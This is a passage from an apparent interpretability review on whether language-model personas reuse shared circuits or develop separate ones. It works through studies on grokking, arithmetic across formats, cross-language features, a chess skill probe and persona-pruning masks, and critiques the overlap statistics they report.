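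The networks formed a shared representation only when their starting weights were small. With large starting weights, they did just as well on the input domains they had trained on but failed on untrained combinations. The gates also supplied these networks' routes in advance, while Csordás and colleagues' networks had to learn theirs. That probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

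### More tasks, fewer special solutions

A network that sees only a few versions of a problem can learn each one separately. With thousands of versions, it is more likely to learn a general method. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul et al., 2023) measures how many versions it takes for this switch to happen.

They gave small transformers prompts of up to 16 examples. Each example had eight numbers and a target equal to their weighted sum plus noise. A "task" was one set of eight weights. A model could memorise the tasks in its training data and work out which one a prompt came from, or it could learn ridge regression, a general method that estimates any set of weights from the examples.

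With up to 16,384 tasks, more training data per task made the model behave more like the memorising solution. With 32,768 or more, it made the model behave more like the general one, even though memorising would have given a lower training error. In a smaller model, this change came between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Stronger weight decay also lowered the threshold.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, later explained the switch as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. After *N* steps of training:

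*log odds of the memorising solution = γ × N^(1 − a) × ΔL − P*

ΔL is how much lower the memorising solution's error is on the training tasks, and *P* is a penalty for its extra complexity. The constants γ, *a* and one more inside *P* have to be fitted to each kind of problem. With only these three fitted, the formula predicted the models' outputs very accurately in three kinds of problem, including Raventós and colleagues' regression task.

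Early in training, the penalty dominates and the model learns the general solution. As *N* grows, the first term can outweigh the penalty. Raventós and colleagues had concluded that with enough tasks, more training only strengthens the general solution, but Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks. Wider networks also memorised more, as if their penalty for complexity were smaller.

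A separate adder for the pirate is somewhat like a memorising solution in that it adds complexity to serve one case, but, as in the description-length argument, it doesn't improve the predictions. ΔL is therefore close to zero, and the first term stays smaller than the penalty however long training lasts. For a dunce who always forgets to carry the one, a special circuit could improve the predictions, and a wide network with long training might acquire it. A small correction after the shared adder would achieve the same improvement with a lower penalty.

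One weakness of the analogy is that both studies compare a model's outputs with those of ideal solutions and don't look for circuits in the weights. A network could behave exactly like the general solution and still contain two copies of it.

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, studied networks that receive noisy evidence about a point and judge which side of several boundaries it lies on. They proved that any system that does this optimally must contain an estimate of the point's position, provided that there are at least as many boundaries as dimensions. An accurate probability for one boundary implies a distance from it, and the distances from enough boundaries in different directions fix the position. Some noise is necessary, because without it every probability would be 0 or 1 and would not indicate distance. Recurrent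 networks and GPT-2-style transformers trained on such tasks did learn representations of this kind.

For example, a pirate might price a ship's cargo, a physicist might estimate how low the ship sits, and the Assistant might advise on loading it. All three answers depend on the same facts about the cargo, so a model that is good at all of them needs to represent those facts. The theorem gives a reason to expect a shared representation that every persona's circuits can read, though it doesn't rule out a second copy.

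### The same fact at two depths

One well-studied reason a transformer may store the same fact twice is that each layer has its own weights, so a late layer can't look up a fact that only an early layer stores. Wang, Yue and colleagues showed this effect in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), using invented facts with the same structure as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". An eight-layer transformer had to combine two such facts in a single pass, without writing down the intermediate step.

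The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but at that point it got at most 9.2% of new combinations right. After roughly 50 times as much training, it got nearly all of them right. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*. But even after 2 million steps, the model couldn't combine two facts that had each appeared in training only on their own, never as part of any combination.

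Wang and colleagues traced the cause by swapping activations between runs. The lower layers look up the first fact and pass "Michelle" to the upper layers, which look up her birth year in a second copy of the facts. Training had put a fact into this second copy only if it was the second fact in some combination, so facts that had appeared only on their own were missing from it.

Duplicating the facts still needs less storage than memorising every combination. One dataset had 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, or 40,000 facts, and about 274,000 combinations in training. Memorising all the facts and combinations would take about 314,000 entries, while two copies of the facts take at most 80,000. A single copy would take 40,000, but a standard transformer can't use the same layer twice in one pass.

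When the task was to compare two people's ages, the model looked up both ages at the same time in its lower layers. It therefore needed only one copy of each fact, and it could compare facts that had never appeared in a comparison before. The same type of network duplicated facts only when it had to look them up one after the other.

Niu (2026) followed this up with four designs in *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*. The standard transformer failed on the unpractised combinations, as before. Designs that ran the same few layers repeatedly or read from one shared memory at several depths succeeded. Niu then edited single facts and checked whether the two-step answers changed to match. In the designs with a shared memory, between 71% and 96% of the answers did, depending on the training run, compared with at most 3% in the standard transformer.

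The looped design reached only 4% to 30%, although it uses the same weights on every pass. This affects how to interpret editing tests of personas. If a researcher edits a fact while the Assistant is speaking and the pirate's answers change too, the two probably share a store. If the pirate's answers don't change, the personas may have separate copies, or the edit may have failed to carry over.

Accounts of what happens during grokking differ. Wang and colleagues inferred that the model first memorises combinations and only later builds the two-step circuit. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) studied transformers that share weights across layers and found that a model follows the same path on familiar material before and after grokking. On this account, the later training fits memorised facts into a path that already exists. If so, a persona could fail at a skill even though most of the circuit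 for it is in place.

Having copies of a circuit at different layers doesn't by itself give any persona its own circuit, because every persona's computation passes through both copies. But it could do so indirectly if personas came to rely on different copies. For example, if a pirate's "three dozen doubloons" takes a few extra layers to decode into 36, the pirate might depend on a later copy of the adder than the Assistant does. Ablating the early copy would then mainly impair the Assistant's addition. Giving both personas the same addition problem in identical words would show whether the difference came from the character or the phrasing.

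### What this predicts for personas

| Condition | Favours reuse | Favours duplication | Personas in a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place and format of the inputs | The same | Different inputs, outputs or depths | Mostly the same, unless the phrasing is unusual |
| Correct output | The same in every context | Depends on the context | The same for sums, but not for a dunce's mistakes |
| Timing | One use at a time | Several at the same token | Almost always one at a time |
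| Variety in training | Many contexts | A few contexts, trained for a long time | Many characters in pretraining, then mostly the Assistant |
| Spare capacity | Little | Plenty | More in larger models |

Basic arithmetic meets nearly all the conditions for reuse, so a pirate persona is unlikely to have an entire addition circuit of its own. Separate circuits are more likely for skills whose correct output depends on the speaker, especially in large models trained on one persona for a long time.

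It is harder to predict whether a skill that only one persona practises will get its own circuit. If calling software tools appears only in the Assistant's training, there is no second use of the skill for training to merge with the first. Even then, the Assistant wouldn't need an entirely separate circuit. It could reuse existing circuits for copying names and matching brackets and add a new final stage, much as Shi and colleagues' networks shared their early layers and specialised in the later ones.

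## Circuit reuse across tasks, languages and skill levels

A persona is one kind of context, and other kinds are easier to study. A researcher can change a prompt's task, wording or language while keeping the required skill the same, then check whether the model still uses the same circuit. The toy networks that learned addition twice show that a network doesn't always reuse a circuit for the same skill.

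### Copying a name and copying a colour

GPT-2 Small can complete sentences like "Matthew and Robert had fun at school. Robert gave a ring to" with "Matthew". Researchers call this task indirect-object identification, and its circuit is among the best studied in any language model. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) traced the same circuit in the larger GPT-2 Medium and asked whether the model also uses it for other tasks.

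The researchers used *path patching*. They ran the model on two versions of a sentence, one in which Robert gives the ring and one in which Matthew does. They then copied a single attention head's output from one run into the other while holding the other heads fixed. If the model's preference between the names shifted, that head affected the answer directly. Next they looked for the heads that influence those heads, working backwards through the network.

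The circuit has three steps. Some heads detect that "Robert" appears twice. *Inhibition heads* then signal that the repeated name is the wrong one. Finally, *mover heads*, which copy whatever they attend to into the output, attend to "Matthew".

In the second task, the model reads a list containing a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and must give the colour of the pencil. It again detects a repeated word ("pencil"), and mover heads again copy a word from earlier in the text. Between these steps, the colour circuit directs the mover heads toward the word to copy, whereas the name circuit steers them away from words to ignore. Merullo and colleagues compared the top 2% of heads for each task and found that 25 out of 32, or 78%, were the same.

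They also tested the overlap causally. GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly, although it always named one of the three colours in the list. The inhibition heads were active, but they attended to both right and wrong colours. The researchers forced these heads, and another head that lowers the probability of whatever it attends to, to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

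The researchers had to know the right answer to pick out the wrong colours, so the score isn't surprising. The better evidence is that the mover heads, which they hadn't altered, attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit. The two tasks therefore seem to use the same copying mechanism under different control. Personas would follow this pattern on a larger scale if they shared circuits but each controlled them differently.

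Tasks don't always share circuits. Merullo and colleagues note that GPT-2 Small's circuit for judging which of two years is later has essentially nothing in common with its name circuit. But a pirate persona and a physicist persona adding the same two numbers need the same operation, so they are better candidates for sharing a circuit than the name and colour tasks are.

### How much overlap counts as sharing

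An overlap of 78% is less impressive if unrelated tasks overlap almost as much. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits from five models for six tasks, including addition and school science questions. When they built the circuits from whole attention heads and MLP blocks, ablating another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as ablating its own. With one common extraction method, the difference was only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy.

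Building the circuits from single neurons raised the difference to 29.4 points, but the neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit.

This weakens the 78% figure but doesn't overturn the finding. Much of the overlap in Li and Subramani's results came from MLP blocks, whereas Merullo and colleagues counted only heads. Their causal test also shows that the shared heads perform the same function in both tasks, which can't be established by measuring overlap alone.

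The result matters more for how to test whether personas share circuits. If ablating whole MLP blocks impairs addition equally in the pirate and Assistant personas, each could still have its own addition circuit inside those blocks. Even if the two personas use different neurons, those neurons may differ no more than the ones the Assistant uses for two different sums. Overlap between personas therefore means little without comparing it to the overlap within one persona and between unrelated skills.

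Changes of wording also give a baseline. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, inserted "Mary was happy" into the middle of sentences in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives someone a drink. Both names now appear twice, so a circuit that rules out the repeated name should fail. GPT-2 Small still ranked "Mary" above "John" about 89% of the time. The circuit it used had all 26 components and all 110 connections of the original, plus ten more connections that carry information about the second "Mary".

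They also found that, with the rest of the model ablated, the original circuit did better on the new sentences than the complete model. The ablation had removed the information that "Mary" was repeated, so "John" was the only repeated name the circuit could detect. A researcher who ran a pirate persona's arithmetic circuit alone could overrate it in the same way.

Other tasks show less reuse. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits for variants of one task had an average Jaccard overlap between 0.30 and 0.66. In one case, a circuit found on one variant reproduced 39% of the model's behaviour on a second variant, while the second variant's own circuit reproduced 93%. This is another reason to give two personas the same problem in identical words.

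### The same sum in digits and in words

Arithmetic is closer to the pirate example. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same sums in digits and in the number words of three languages. For each format, they estimated every MLP neuron's effect on the answer and took the top 1% as the circuit.

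| Format | Example | Median accuracy | Mean Jaccard overlap with the digit circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 44 + 22 = | 87.4% | |
| English | forty-four plus twenty-two equals | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish | cuarenta y cuatro más veintidós es igual a | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian | quarantaquattro più ventidue fa | 6.8% | 0.069 |

An overlap of 0.145 means that about a quarter of the neurons in the digit circuit are also in the English one. This is much higher than the overlap of about 0.005 expected between two random sets of this size.

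Models with more overlap were also more accurate in English (a correlation of 0.75) and in Spanish (0.58), but the trend in Italian was not statistically significant. On individual problems, answers in words were almost always wrong when the digit circuit contributed little to them, and more likely to be right, though still often wrong, when it contributed a lot.

To test whether the circuit affected the answers, de Varda and colleagues ran the models on a subtraction problem and gave the digit-circuit neurons the values they take on the matching addition problem. The further this moved a model towards the addition answer, the more likely the model was to solve that problem without help. This held in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format. The researchers don't yet have a theory of why overlap predicts success.

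The same measurement could help show why a persona is bad at sums. If the Assistant's addition neurons contribute little to the persona's wrong answers, the persona isn't using that circuit. If they contribute a lot, something later in the model probably overrides the result. A persona with its own addition circuit would give right answers with little contribution from the Assistant's neurons, but de Varda and colleagues saw almost nothing like this when they changed the format.

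In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) compared the connections between attention heads and MLP blocks, and also found similar circuits for sums in digits and in words. The models used a noticeably different circuit when they only had to spell out an expression such as "2 * 1 + 3" without solving it. So the circuit depended more on the operation than on the vocabulary. Kisako and colleagues add that a low overlap doesn't prove independence, because a few shared connections may account for much of the computation.

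Models also use addition circuits when nobody has asked for a sum. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that helps to add numbers ending in 6 and 9, such as 36 + 59. The feature is also active when the model predicts the publication year of volume 36 of a journal first published in 1960, since 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced it with a feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that a model can use the same addition feature in very different contexts, since a citation differs more from a plain sum than a pirate persona's answer to that sum would, but it concerns only one feature.

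Reuse still can't be assumed. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) warn against presuming either reuse or its failure in a new setting. They looked for attention heads in the small model Pythia-410M that respond to how many Bs and Cs a prompt contains. They chose sets of eight heads using one ordering of the letters, then tested them on other orderings. The scores ranged from 0.89 to −0.84, where 1 means that the heads fully reproduce the effect of changing the counts and 0 means no improvement over leaving the model alone.

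Eight attention heads chosen using letter prompts also mattered when the model judged which of two claims had more reports supporting it. Ablating them lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, compared with 0.8 for random heads and 15.2 for heads chosen using the reports. But both tasks ended in "yes" or "no", so the heads may help produce the answer word but play no part in comparing the evidence. Persona tests have the same problem, since two characters who both reply "95" might share only the circuit that outputs "95".

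### One opposite in three languages

Anthropic asks in a plain-language summary of its research whether there is a separate "French Claude" and "Chinese Claude" or whether the languages share a core. This is almost the same as the question about personas, with languages in place of characters.

Lindsey and colleagues studied circuit reuse across languages by asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three languages share features for smallness and oppositeness, which together activate features for largeness. Separate features track the prompt's language and help select "large", "grand" or "大" as the output.

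Replacing the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt made the model give a synonym in whichever language it was using. Replacing the "small" features with "hot" features made it give that language's word for "cold". Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. The synonym swap needed about six times the features' normal strength, so the identified features are probably only part of the mechanism.

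They also compared the features active on paragraphs and their translations. Features in the first and last layers were highly language-specific, while many more were shared in the middle layers. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports the same pattern in models trained on between 20% and 90% English text, except that circuits for words such as determiners and prepositions stay mostly language-specific. This suggests that sharing doesn't require one language to dominate training. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, the shared features connect more strongly to English words than to their equivalents in other languages. The Assistant could similarly be a default persona, with easier access to shared circuits but no circuits of its own.

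Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model does, according to Anthropic, and the increase is especially large for languages with different scripts. Cammarata's image networks would suggest the opposite, since their broad neurons split into specific ones as the networks grew. A small language model may share less because it hasn't learned the general concepts. This comparison covers only two models, but it is a reason to doubt that extra capacity automatically leads to separate circuits.

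Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) report in *Circuits Updates*, a set of preliminary findings from Anthropic, that translated passages share more features as they get longer. The last sentences of matching paragraphs overlapped more than the first, while unrelated sentences showed the reverse. They think the model builds up a fuller understanding as it reads. A fair comparison of personas should therefore use passages of equal length and measure them at the same point.

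In one respect, personas should share even more circuitry than languages do, because a pirate and the Assistant can both write in English. But a change of persona, unlike translation, may turn a right answer into a wrong one, as when the model plays a dunce.

### Skill as a setting in a chess model

A chess model is the closest small analogue of a language model playing personas, because its correct output depends on whose moves it is predicting. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained small transformers to predict the next character in the written moves of 16 million human games. To predict a weak player's moves well, the model has to produce weak moves.

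Karvonen then trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read information from a network's activations. In the larger, 50-million-parameter model, the probes identified the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% in an untrained network. They worked across games by many different players, which suggests a common representation of the board. When Karvonen erased a piece from this representation, 92% of the model's moves were legal on a board without that piece, compared with about 41% before the change.

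Another probe could tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, so the model also estimates skill. To steer this estimate, Karvonen averaged the activations from 2,000 high-skill games, subtracted the average from 2,000 low-skill games, and added or subtracted the resulting direction during play. The larger model's win rates against the lowest level of the chess program Stockfish were:

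| Starting position | Skill direction subtracted | No steering | Skill direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.9% | 69.6% | 72.3% |
| After 20 random moves | 5.9% | 16.7% | 43.2% |

Adding the skill direction barely helped in games from the standard position, perhaps because the model was already playing about as well as it could. In games that began with random moves, it made the win rate 2.6 times as high. The skill probe classified 99.4% of these games as low-skill, which suggests that the model treated the strange opening as a sign of bad players and continued in that style. Some of its weak play was therefore imitation, and adding the direction recovered ability it already had. When a model playing a dunce gets sums wrong, that could also be imitation.

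Subtracting skill left over 98% of the model's moves legal, so the model probably still tracked the board and won less often because it chose worse moves, rather than because the network was damaged. Karvonen suggests that the model works out the board and some candidate moves while it estimates skill, and that the skill estimate influences its choice of move in the last layers. This suggestion is based on the board probe being most accurate in the middle to late layers and the skill probe in the final one, but the model may not use information in the layer where a probe reads it most accurately.

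These results suggest that the model uses the same board representation for strong and weak play, and that its estimate of player skill can be controlled, but nobody traced the circuits that choose the moves. The model could have one circuit for choosing moves that the skill estimate adjusts, or separate circuits for strong and weak play that read the same board representation. To test this, a researcher could ablate the components that find a good capture during strong play, then check whether the model also misses captures it would normally find during weak play.

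## Studies reporting separate subnetworks for personas

Karvonen's chess model appeared to use one representation of the board for both strong and weak play. By contrast, several studies of language models report that each persona relies on a subnetwork or a set of features that is largely its own. These studies are the most direct evidence that personas have their own circuits, so it matters whether the parts they separate carry out skills or only produce a character's traits and voice.

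### Cutting a personality out of a model

If a persona occupies only part of a network, a researcher should be able to delete the rest and keep the persona. Ye, Wang and colleagues tried this in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*. They ran 128 sentences of persona-specific text through a model and recorded the average size of the signal that each connection carried. Then they scored every connection:

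*importance = size of the weight × average size of the signal*

For each neuron, they kept the highest-scoring connections (40% of them in the main personality experiment) and set the rest to zero. The kept connections form the persona's mask. The remaining weights keep their original values, so switching personas only means switching masks. Here is an invented example for a neuron with five incoming connections:

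| Connection | Weight | Signal, introvert | Score, introvert | Signal, extravert | Score, extravert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 1.2 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The introvert mask keeps connections 2 and 4, and the extravert mask keeps connections 2 and 3. Both personas use the same weights, so their masks can differ only where their signals differ.

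This version of the method is called Wanda, after an existing pruning technique. Another version, Sparse, also accounts for how much each signal varies. For opposite personas, such as power-seeking and power-rejecting, Ye and colleagues added a *contrastive* variant. It scores each connection by how differently the two personas use it and assigns it to the persona that uses it more.

The masks changed how the models behaved. In a multiple-choice test of role-play, Llama-2-13B's accuracy on characters from *Friends* rose from 18.4% with a prompt to 41.8% with a Sparse mask. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on *The Merchant of Venice* rose from 41.7% to 70.8%. But the two models' prompt scores are identical to two decimal places on all five scripts. This is very unlikely for different models, so at least one set of gains is uncertain.

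The results on traits were mixed. With Llama-2-13B, contrastive masks raised accuracy on a hallucination test from 58.5% to as much as 96%, but on a power-seeking test they raised it from 41% to at most 56.5%. Each power-seeking question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50% on average. The scores come in steps of half a point, which suggests the test had 200 questions. If so, random guessing would score between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time, a range that includes 56.5%.

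General ability fell only slightly. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam, fell from 37.8% to 36.9% with Wanda and 36.2% with Sparse. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text, accuracy fell from 67.5% to 66.8% and 65.3%. Both tests have four options, so chance is 25%. HellaSwag is more informative because the unpruned model scored 42.5 points above chance on it, compared with only 12.8 on MMLU. Sparse removed about 5% of that margin on HellaSwag and an eighth on MMLU.

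These scores are some evidence against personas having their own separate skills. If the unpruned model answered such questions with circuits that a given personality type doesn't use, a mask made for that type should have deleted many of those circuits. The mask might still have kept some by accident, since large weights tend to score well for every persona.

### Restoring one layer at a time

Ye and colleagues also tested whether the deletions caused the change in personality. They used the Myers–Briggs questionnaire, which sorts people into 16 types by four pairs of traits, though they acknowledge that it isn't a validated psychological test. Without a mask, Llama-3-8B answered as an ENFJ (extraverted, intuitive, feeling and judging). With a mask for INFP, which replaces extraverted with introverted and judging with perceiving, it gave 15 perceiving answers and 4 judging ones.

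The researchers then restored the deleted weights in one matrix at a time. Restoring an attention matrix in the first layer left the split at 17 perceiving and 2 judging. Restoring an MLP matrix in layer 3 changed it to 6 and 13, and restoring one in layer 25 changed it to 9 and 10. The deletions in those two MLP matrices therefore helped produce the INFP answers.

The deleted weights may not be specific to INFP, because masks for different types delete almost the same weights. In Llama-2-13B, pruning also moved the activations far from the original model's, but in nearly the same direction for similar types. At layer 25, the cosine similarity (where 1 means the same direction) between the INFJ and INFP versions was 0.97, compared with 0.44 between either one and the original. A better control would restore only the weights that the INFP mask deletes and the ENFJ mask keeps.

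### How much overlap to expect by chance

For opposite sides of the four trait pairs, the masks differed by only 0.75% to 1.34% on average. The paper doesn't define this percentage precisely. If it is the share *d* of all weights that one mask keeps and the other deletes, and each mask keeps a share *k*, the Jaccard overlap is:

*J = (k − d/2) / (k + d/2)*

With *k* = 0.4, the overlap is 0.97 for the most different pair of masks and 0.98 for the most similar. Even if the percentage counts the weights unique to each mask separately, the overlap is at least 0.93.

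So the masks for introverts and extraverts are nearly identical. But the 1.34% that differs is about 170 million weights in a 13-billion-parameter model, or 17 times the size of the hypothetical skill circuit in the parameter budget. That is enough room for a persona to have its own addition circuit. The high overlap makes it unlikely that a persona has a whole set of separate circuits, but it doesn't rule out a few.

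The same paper gives much lower overlaps for power-seeking and wealth-seeking, two personas that ought to be similar: 0.40 with Wanda and 0.24 with Sparse. To interpret these figures, we need to know how much two random masks would overlap. If each keeps a random share *k* of the weights, both keep a given weight with probability *k*², and at least one keeps it with probability 2*k* − *k*². The expected overlap is therefore about:

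*J = k² / (2k − k²) = k / (2 − k)*

Masks that each keep more than half of the weights must also overlap to some extent, however they are chosen.

| Share each mask keeps | Overlap by chance | Lowest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.11 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.67 | 0.60 |

The paper doesn't state how many weights these masks kept, but its other figures narrow the range. With contrastive pruning, the overlap between power-seeking and wealth-seeking fell to 0.18 and 0.16. Two masks that each keep 60% of the weights must overlap by at least 0.20, so those masks can't have kept 60% or more. Ye and colleagues tested masks that kept 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, so if they used one setting for all four figures, it must have been 20% or 40%. At 40%, the Wanda masks overlap more than expected by chance and the Sparse masks about as much as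 expected. At 20%, both overlap well above chance.

If the setting was 40%, the power-seeking and wealth-seeking masks in Sparse would overlap no more than random ones, which is strange because the personas are related and the masks come from the same weights. The introvert and extravert masks, by contrast, overlap almost completely. The personality types may have answered similar questions, while the power-seeking and wealth-seeking texts were about different subjects, in which case the overlap would depend more on the text than on the persona.

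The contrastive figures are even weaker evidence. For opposing personas, the procedure picks connections for one persona and then excludes them from the other's mask, so the two masks would have no connections in common even if the personas used the network in almost the same way.

### Masks trained for one character

Kim, Tack and colleagues make a stronger case for separate subnetworks in *Persona-Pruner* (2026). They froze the weights of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and trained a mask to keep the 75% of MLP neurons that best preserved the answers of a given persona, such as a 44-year-old financial analyst or a 24-year-old software developer. On a separate benchmark of fictional characters, this pruning lowered an AI judge's average role-play score only from 83.4 to 81.2 out of 100, while the best general-purpose pruning method scored 48.4.

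The researchers also trained one mask on the combined data of ten personas. This shared mask did worse for each persona than that persona's own mask, and Kim and colleagues conclude on a slide that "One shared mask is not enough". Personas with similar descriptions tended to have similar masks (a correlation of 0.65). When the researchers repeated the training with a different random seed, the pairs of personas whose masks had overlapped most did so again (a correlation of 0.99).

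That last figure compares the overlaps between pairs of personas, and doesn't show that training picked the same neurons for the analyst both times. The analyst's two masks could differ substantially while both remained closer to the developer's mask than to a poet's. Measuring the overlap between the analyst's masks from the two runs would test this directly. If training picked largely the same neurons, that overlap should be well above 0.60, the chance level for masks that keep 75%.

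The shared mask's lower score can be explained without assuming that each persona has separate skills. Every mask had to drop a quarter of the neurons. The analyst's mask could drop neurons for slang the analyst never uses, while the shared mask had to work for all ten personas with the same number of neurons. A mask trained only on cooking text would probably outperform a general one on recipes for the same reason.

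The training data also emphasised the differences between personas. Kim and colleagues observe that a model's answers about universal facts tend to stay the same across identities, so they selected questions on which the target persona's activations stood out from those of other personas. Another model then rewrote the answers in the persona's voice. Without this rewriting, the role-play score fell from 80.2 to 39.4, while accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, rose from 71% to 74%. The masks therefore depended heavily on voice, and the selection had removed many of the questions on which one might expect personas to share circuits.

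The drop in PIQA scores may mean that some of the deleted neurons belong to circuits that the Assistant uses and the analyst doesn't. The unpruned model scored 76%, and the masks removed about a fifth of its lead over the 50% expected from guessing. But the best general-purpose pruning method also reduced the score, to 72%, so most of the loss may come from pruning itself. A researcher could test this by giving PIQA to both personas under the analyst's mask and checking whether the Assistant's score falls more.

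### Differences near the end of the network

In *Persona Subgraphs*, Murugan (2025) compared the sparse autoencoder features that eight personas used in Gemma 2 2B and traced how those features were connected, rather than using masks to select weights or neurons. On average, two personas shared only 21.3% of their features, with Jaccard overlaps from 0.159 to 0.271. Each persona had between 620 and 1,369 "signature" features, mostly in layers 21 to 24 of the model's 26, close to where it outputs the next word.

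Random masks in the pruning experiments would give an overlap of roughly 0.21, but the same overlap between the features of Murugan's personas is far above chance, because each persona uses only a tiny part of a very large dictionary. If two personas each used 2,000 out of 400,000 features at random, *k* would be 0.005 and the expected overlap only 0.0025. The abstract doesn't report how many features two answers by the same persona share, which we would need to know to tell whether 0.21 is low.

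Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, also found the clearest differences late in the network, in the final third of the layers in all three models they tested. They gave the models, which each had 32 layers, statements that people with particular personalities, ethical theories or political views would agree with, such as "I believe strongly in family values and traditions". They then compared the activations at the last token with those for statements that didn't fit the persona.

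In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the distance between representations of statements that did and didn't fit an agreeable person rose from 0.40 in an early layer to 27.57 in the last. Part of this increase may only reflect the residual stream growing as more layers add to it. A clustering score that ignores scale rose less, from 0.50 to 0.79.

The researchers then looked for the numbers in the last layer's vector that best identified each persona. The four political personas shared 386 of the 4,096 numbers, and each had between 84 and 227 that were unique to it. The five ethical theories were less distinct from one another. They shared 719 numbers, and each had only 15 to 57 of its own.

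But the models in Cintas and colleagues' study were reading opinions, not playing characters. A conservative statement about family and a liberal one about marriage equality differ in meaning, and a model needs to represent that difference whoever is speaking. The researchers also didn't alter the activations or test any skill.

Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, copied activations between runs to find out how an assigned persona affects a model's answers to an objective task. They found that early MLP layers turned the words describing the persona into richer representations, which attention heads in the middle layers then used to shape the answer. The late layers, where personas differ most, may therefore mainly reflect differences already determined in earlier layers.

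### Same sum, different features

Two personas could share an entire addition circuit even if their features overlap by only 0.21, Murugan's average. Suppose the pirate and the Assistant each use 1,000 features to solve a sum, and 350 of these are the same. Together they use 1,650 distinct features, so the overlap is 350/1,650, or about 0.21. If the addition circuit consists of 50 features, all 50 could be among the shared 350, and the other 650 features of each persona could be for vocabulary, tone and attitude.

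Personas differ greatly in their wording. In *LLMpedia* (2026), GPT-5-mini and Llama-3.3-70B took on different personas, including a left-leaning one and a conservative one, to write encyclopedia articles on the same subjects. The overlap in three-word phrases between two personas' articles was only 0.04 to 0.17. Features that affect wording would therefore differ between personas even if both relied on the same facts.

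The location of Murugan's signature features fits this explanation. *Micro-experiment*, an informal study of gender in the same model, found most gender features in the last four to six layers and suggests they may be there because they handle the wording of a particular language. Features in these layers could easily be selecting "matey" over "sir" after the model has finished the arithmetic.

Sparse autoencoders can also make one mechanism look like two. They sometimes split a broad concept into narrower features (*feature splitting*). An autoencoder might have one feature for carrying a one in ordinary prose and another for doing so in dialect. These features would not add to the Jaccard overlap, even if their directions were nearly parallel and they fed the same later neurons. Comparing the features' directions and effects would reveal this.

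A persona is more than a writing style, though. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compared directions associated with a persona across several subjects with directions associated with writing style. The overlap was 0.182 on a scale from 0 to 1, far above the 0.0016 expected by chance, but about 82% of the persona's directions lay outside the style directions. Only about 10% overlapped with topic. The part that isn't style could consist of goals, attitudes and beliefs, without any arithmetic.

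The missing same-persona comparison may matter even more. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) examined personality-related neurons in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. For a single personality trait, the pattern of neurons varied so much between situations that the largest differences were about as big as those between distinct personalities. If a pirate at sea and the same pirate in a tavern differ as much as a pirate and a physicist, low overlap between the pirate and the physicist is weak evidence that they use separate circuits. These are the largest differences, though, and typical situations may differ less.

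Murugan's figures are also similar to the 0.145 that de Varda and colleagues found between the neurons for sums written in digits and those for sums written in English words. Features and neurons aren't directly comparable, but 0.21 isn't obviously too low for a shared skill.

### Changing a character and changing a skill

The researchers' interventions are a good reply to these objections because they changed the models' behavior. Ye and colleagues changed models' questionnaire answers by masking weights and partly reversed the change by restoring them. Murugan reports that strengthening a persona's signature features reliably transformed the model's output. If the differences were only by-products of other processing, these interventions should have had little effect.

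These experiments are good evidence that the components influence personality, but a control feature would produce the same results. For example, turning up a "pessimist" feature could change how a model describes its chances in a chess game without affecting how it finds moves. The ownership score requires removing a component and then comparing how well two personas perform the same skill, and none of these experiments did that.

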